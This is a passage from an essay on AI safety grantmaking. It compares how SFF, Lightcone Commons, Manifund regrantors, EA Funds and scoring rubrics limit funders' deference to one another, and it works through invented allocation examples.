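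### Several recommenders valuing the same applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several recommenders to value the same applicants before it allocates any money. Each recommender states how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and the funder likewise states how much he wants to entrust to each recommender. According to Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, everyone then takes turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that point.

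In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good each thinks an applicant would do with its first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values | Grant | Grant if Ben copies Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 4, 1 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Y | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 | $300,000 | $0 |

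In the first round, Ana gives $100,000 to X and Ben gives $100,000 to Z. In the second, Ana gives to X again because she values its second $100,000 at 6 and Y's first at only 5. She gives to Y in the third round. Ben gives to Z every time, so Z gets $300,000 even though Ana thinks it is worthless. A committee that needed both of them to agree would have given Z nothing.

But if Ben decides that Ana knows better and replaces his figures with hers, Z gets nothing, and nobody could tell from the final grants that he had ever liked it. SFF's process allows this, because recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their figures during the round. They can also see each other's notes, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 recommenders.

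The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results suggest that its recommenders don't copy each other very much. Six people worked in a main track, and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 drew money from only one track and nine from all three. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the main track recommended only $46,000. These differences overstate the disagreement, though, because the tracks had different aims and one track may give nothing to a group that another has already funded well.

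The twelve recommenders also do not have equal influence. SFF had expected the freedom track to direct $2–4 million, but its three members directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six in the main track. Tallinn decides whom to trust, so a mistake in his view of the recommenders affects the whole round. SFF partly offsets this with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's figures with equal weight. It directed $3.58 million.

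The main drawback is the time required. In 2026 the recommenders faced more than 200 applications with a nominal 30 hours each, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the nominal hours, and he still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". SFF expects recommenders only to skim every application, but someone with nine minutes per proposal has a strong reason to rely on a colleague's notes. *SFF is very suboptimal* also criticizes the process for a poor division of labor and too little information about particular organizations.

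SFF's process therefore makes copying less likely but doesn't prevent it. It reduces the problem of shared background only if the funder picks recommenders who differ, as SFF tried to do with its tracks.

### Speculation grants

SFF also uses its quick grants, which it calls speculation grants, to screen applicants. To be sure that SFF's recommenders will consider it, a group normally needs a speculation grant from at least one of roughly 40 grantors, though a recommender can let in a group without one. Because one grantor's support is enough, a group can still be considered after a lead funder turns it down.

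In 2025, groups on SFF's final list had already received about $6.7 million in speculation grants, and the recommenders later endorsed 91% of it, all but $0.59 million. That percentage may overstate how often the two sets of people independently agreed, because it leaves out any group that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation. The $0.59 million comes entirely from seven groups that the recommenders supported for less than they had already received. The recommenders also knew that nearly every applicant had already impressed someone, so some of the agreement could be copying.

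Speculation grants let one grantor fund a project without waiting for others, so the first funding decision is less likely to copy someone else's judgment. They do little to reduce the influence of shared background unless the grantors come from different circles.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, whose team had helped build SFF's software, opened the same kind of process to other donors. He explains in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) that donors rank projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor brings $3 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, and another brings $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each ends up paying $75,000,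 and neither gains by waiting for the other to pay first.

A donor who brings her own evaluator might need only two or three hours for a round. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for choosing among the platform's evaluators and 50 for picking projects directly. Fees add 5% to the cost of the grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to the platform.

Most busy newcomers will probably take the ten-hour option. They would have to judge the evaluators, which may be easier than judging interpretability research, but if a hundred donors all choose the same three evaluators, their donations will reflect only three opinions. An evaluator who attracts $2 million also earns $40,000. This payment rewards careful written reasoning, but it may equally reward telling donors what they already believe.

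By default, evaluators can see one another's funding orders, and Habryka mentions no rule that they must finish their own first. Unlike SFF, he doesn't require them to read every application. Mowshowitz plans to ignore projects outside his main interests, which should give him more time for the ones he understands. But applications will get fewer second opinions, and some may not be evaluated thoroughly by anyone.

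Habryka chooses the evaluators himself, except those whom donors bring. He wants people with very different worldviews, and no participant can block another's grant. But the platform will broaden the range of backgrounds in the field only to the extent that he and the donors look beyond people they already know. Tallinn and Moskovitz were two of the biggest funders he named for the first round. He knew little about the smaller and anonymous donors' giving, so it isn't clear how many of them were new to the field.

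Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants and published a report on what it funded. In July, Habryka had expected donors to distribute $15–25 million in that round. Someone would have to compare the evaluators' first drafts with their final funding orders to find out whether they kept their own views, because the size of the round can't show that.

The platform also has its own version of speculation grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to it, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. This lets a project start work before the round ends and rewards grantors who spot good projects early. But it rewards them for predicting the evaluators' opinions as well as for forming their own. Donors who guessed what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would support had much the same problem.

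### Independent regrantors

Manifund's regrantors come closer to deciding alone, since each has a budget and doesn't have to persuade a committee. This arrangement is also cheap to run. With about one full-time employee, the platform moved about $6 million in 2025 through 234 grants averaging about $26,000.

The regrantors can still copy one another, because Manifund publishes their grants and comments as they come in. Four regrantors backed the research group Timaeus, and an outsider can't tell how many of them would have funded it without seeing the others' support. Regranting is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse, though small budgets limit the damage.

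Manifund's advertised successes can't show how well its regrantors choose, but its public records allow a fairer test. Someone could list every first grant a regrantor made three years ago, including the failures, and see what each recipient went on to do. Few other funding arrangements in AI safety leave enough evidence for that.

Whether regranting offsets funders' shared background depends on who gets the budgets. A new donor who gave ten budgets to well-known AI safety researchers would mostly make grants faster. If she gave half of them to people who had worked in Congress, in computer security or at ordinary foundations, she would be more likely to hear about projects that the usual funders overlook.

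### Separating EA Funds from Open Philanthropy

In 2023 Open Philanthropy and EA Funds tried to make EA Funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. The chairs of two of EA Funds' funds, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

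The clearest sign that fund managers were deferring to another funder comes from *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), which describes several conversations with managers who thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked for this deference, and both calebp, who ran EA Funds, and the Open Philanthropy grantmaker evaluating it thought it unnecessary.

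Under the new arrangement, both chairs were to step down, and another board member would take over Zabel's meetings. The six-month, two-to-one match described earlier covered both funds, up to $3.5 million each. Zabel said the match was meant to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy. It excluded the field's largest donors because their money could have made the funds dependent on them instead.

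The LTFF was more successful than the infrastructure fund at attracting other donors. calebp had expected fundraising to be hard and the LTFF to raise about $720,000 over the six months. By late December the LTFF had claimed its full match, so other donors must have given at least $1.75 million. The infrastructure fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and EA Funds didn't expect it to claim the rest.

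Independence also had drawbacks. EA Funds had to spend more time fundraising, and it expected to reject good applications for lack of money. It had already found it hard to hire fund managers, partly because few people had grantmaking experience. The LTFF made far fewer grants in 2025 and closed the next year. Many things could have caused that, but a small fund risks shrinking when it gives up a large funder's money.

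Separating the funds from Open Philanthropy reduced two sources of agreement. Fund managers had less reason to please Open Philanthropy, and its staff no longer chaired the funds. But as one commenter noticed, Open Philanthropy staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers. New chairs might also come from the same small community, with much the same training and reading.

### Written scoring rubrics

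Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, wants funders to write down their criteria and how much each one counts. He spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where numbers weren't available, a panel of independent judges scored detailed descriptions, and the organizers averaged the scores and published them.

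Green-Lowe would let grantmakers overrule a score they disagree with, as long as they explain why in writing. He argues that without written criteria, a funder can't tell whether it is supporting its stated goals or just the projects its staff like.

One objection is that applicants would game the criteria. If a funder awarded points for meetings with congressional offices, lobbying groups would hold more and shorter meetings. Lightcone Commons finds that philanthropy in general has few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that are hard to game. A homelessness charity can count the apartments it provides, which are hard to fake and clearly useful, but nothing an AI policy group can count in its second year is as closely tied to its goal of preventing a catastrophe.

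Green-Lowe himself points out that funders in AI governance rarely learn which grants succeeded, and they would need that information to set the rubric's weights. Even if nobody could show that the weights were right, a rubric could still let others see and criticize a funder's reasoning.

A rubric should reduce copying, because another funder's support earns an applicant no points unless the rubric includes it as a criterion. Funders would keep their differences if each used its own rubric, but if they all adopted the same one, applicants would shape their plans to fit it, and every funder would make the same mistake of overlooking whatever it left out.

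### Writing down a judgment first

A funder's easiest safeguard is to record her own rating of a project before asking what anyone else decided. She can still change her mind afterward. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) reports that the fund's managers combined independent voting with a discussion to reach consensus.

Reporting one's own evaluation separately from one's final decision mostly helps other donors, since the decision itself stays the same. Suppose a follower likes a group, then hears that a careful lead funder declined it on merit, and reasonably decides not to give. If she reports only that she declined, the next donor sees two declines and may think even less of the group. If she also reports that her own evaluation was favorable until she heard about the first decline, the next donor has one favorable judgment and one unfavorable one.

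Recorded ratings would also let funders measure how much they defer. If a fund kept each manager's first and final scores, it could see after a few years whose scores changed most and whether the changes improved them. SFF and Lightcone Commons could do this within their existing systems by locking a first set of figures before discussion starts.

This takes a few minutes per application and the discipline not to look at other funders' decisions first. It works only if the funder has evaluated the project, since a made-up number adds nothing. It also doesn't remove the effect of shared background, because five people who have read the same things can make the same mistake without consulting each other.

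### The case against more funders

None of these arrangements creates a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving. The adviser who wanted two organizations of that size conceded that there are good arguments against it. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new funders may hire them away from existing ones and inherit their views. New funders would probably choose less well for the first few years, and two organizations need two sets of staff to move the same money. Both can end up investigating the same group, or each can write it a large check without knowing about the other's. More funders also make the unilateralist's curse worse.

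He replied that funders could hire from outside the usual pool, such as from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs, and that donors could expand existing mid-sized funds instead of founding new ones. He also doubted that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. If he is right, money sent to Coefficient might wait a long time to be spent. But aid workers would need time to learn about AI safety, and until then his opponents would be right about the quality of their grants.

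How much that matters depends on which groups the new funder evaluates. In the earlier Bayes example, the lead funder supported 12 good groups and 8 bad ones out of 100, and declined 8 good and 72 bad. Suppose a less skilled newcomer approves 50% of good groups and 20% of bad ones. If it evaluates only the 80 that the lead funder declined, it funds 4 good groups and about 14 bad ones, so only 22% of its grants go to good groups. If it hired people who share the lead funder's blind spots, it might find only one or two of the 8 good groups.

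The same newcomer would do better with 100 groups that nobody had evaluated, funding 10 good groups and 16 bad ones. That raises the share of good ones to 38%, which is still well below the lead funder's 60%, but the lead funder might never have reached those groups. An inexperienced donor who wants to make an independent contribution should probably start with unevaluated groups, and return to groups that other funders declined once she knows why they were declined.
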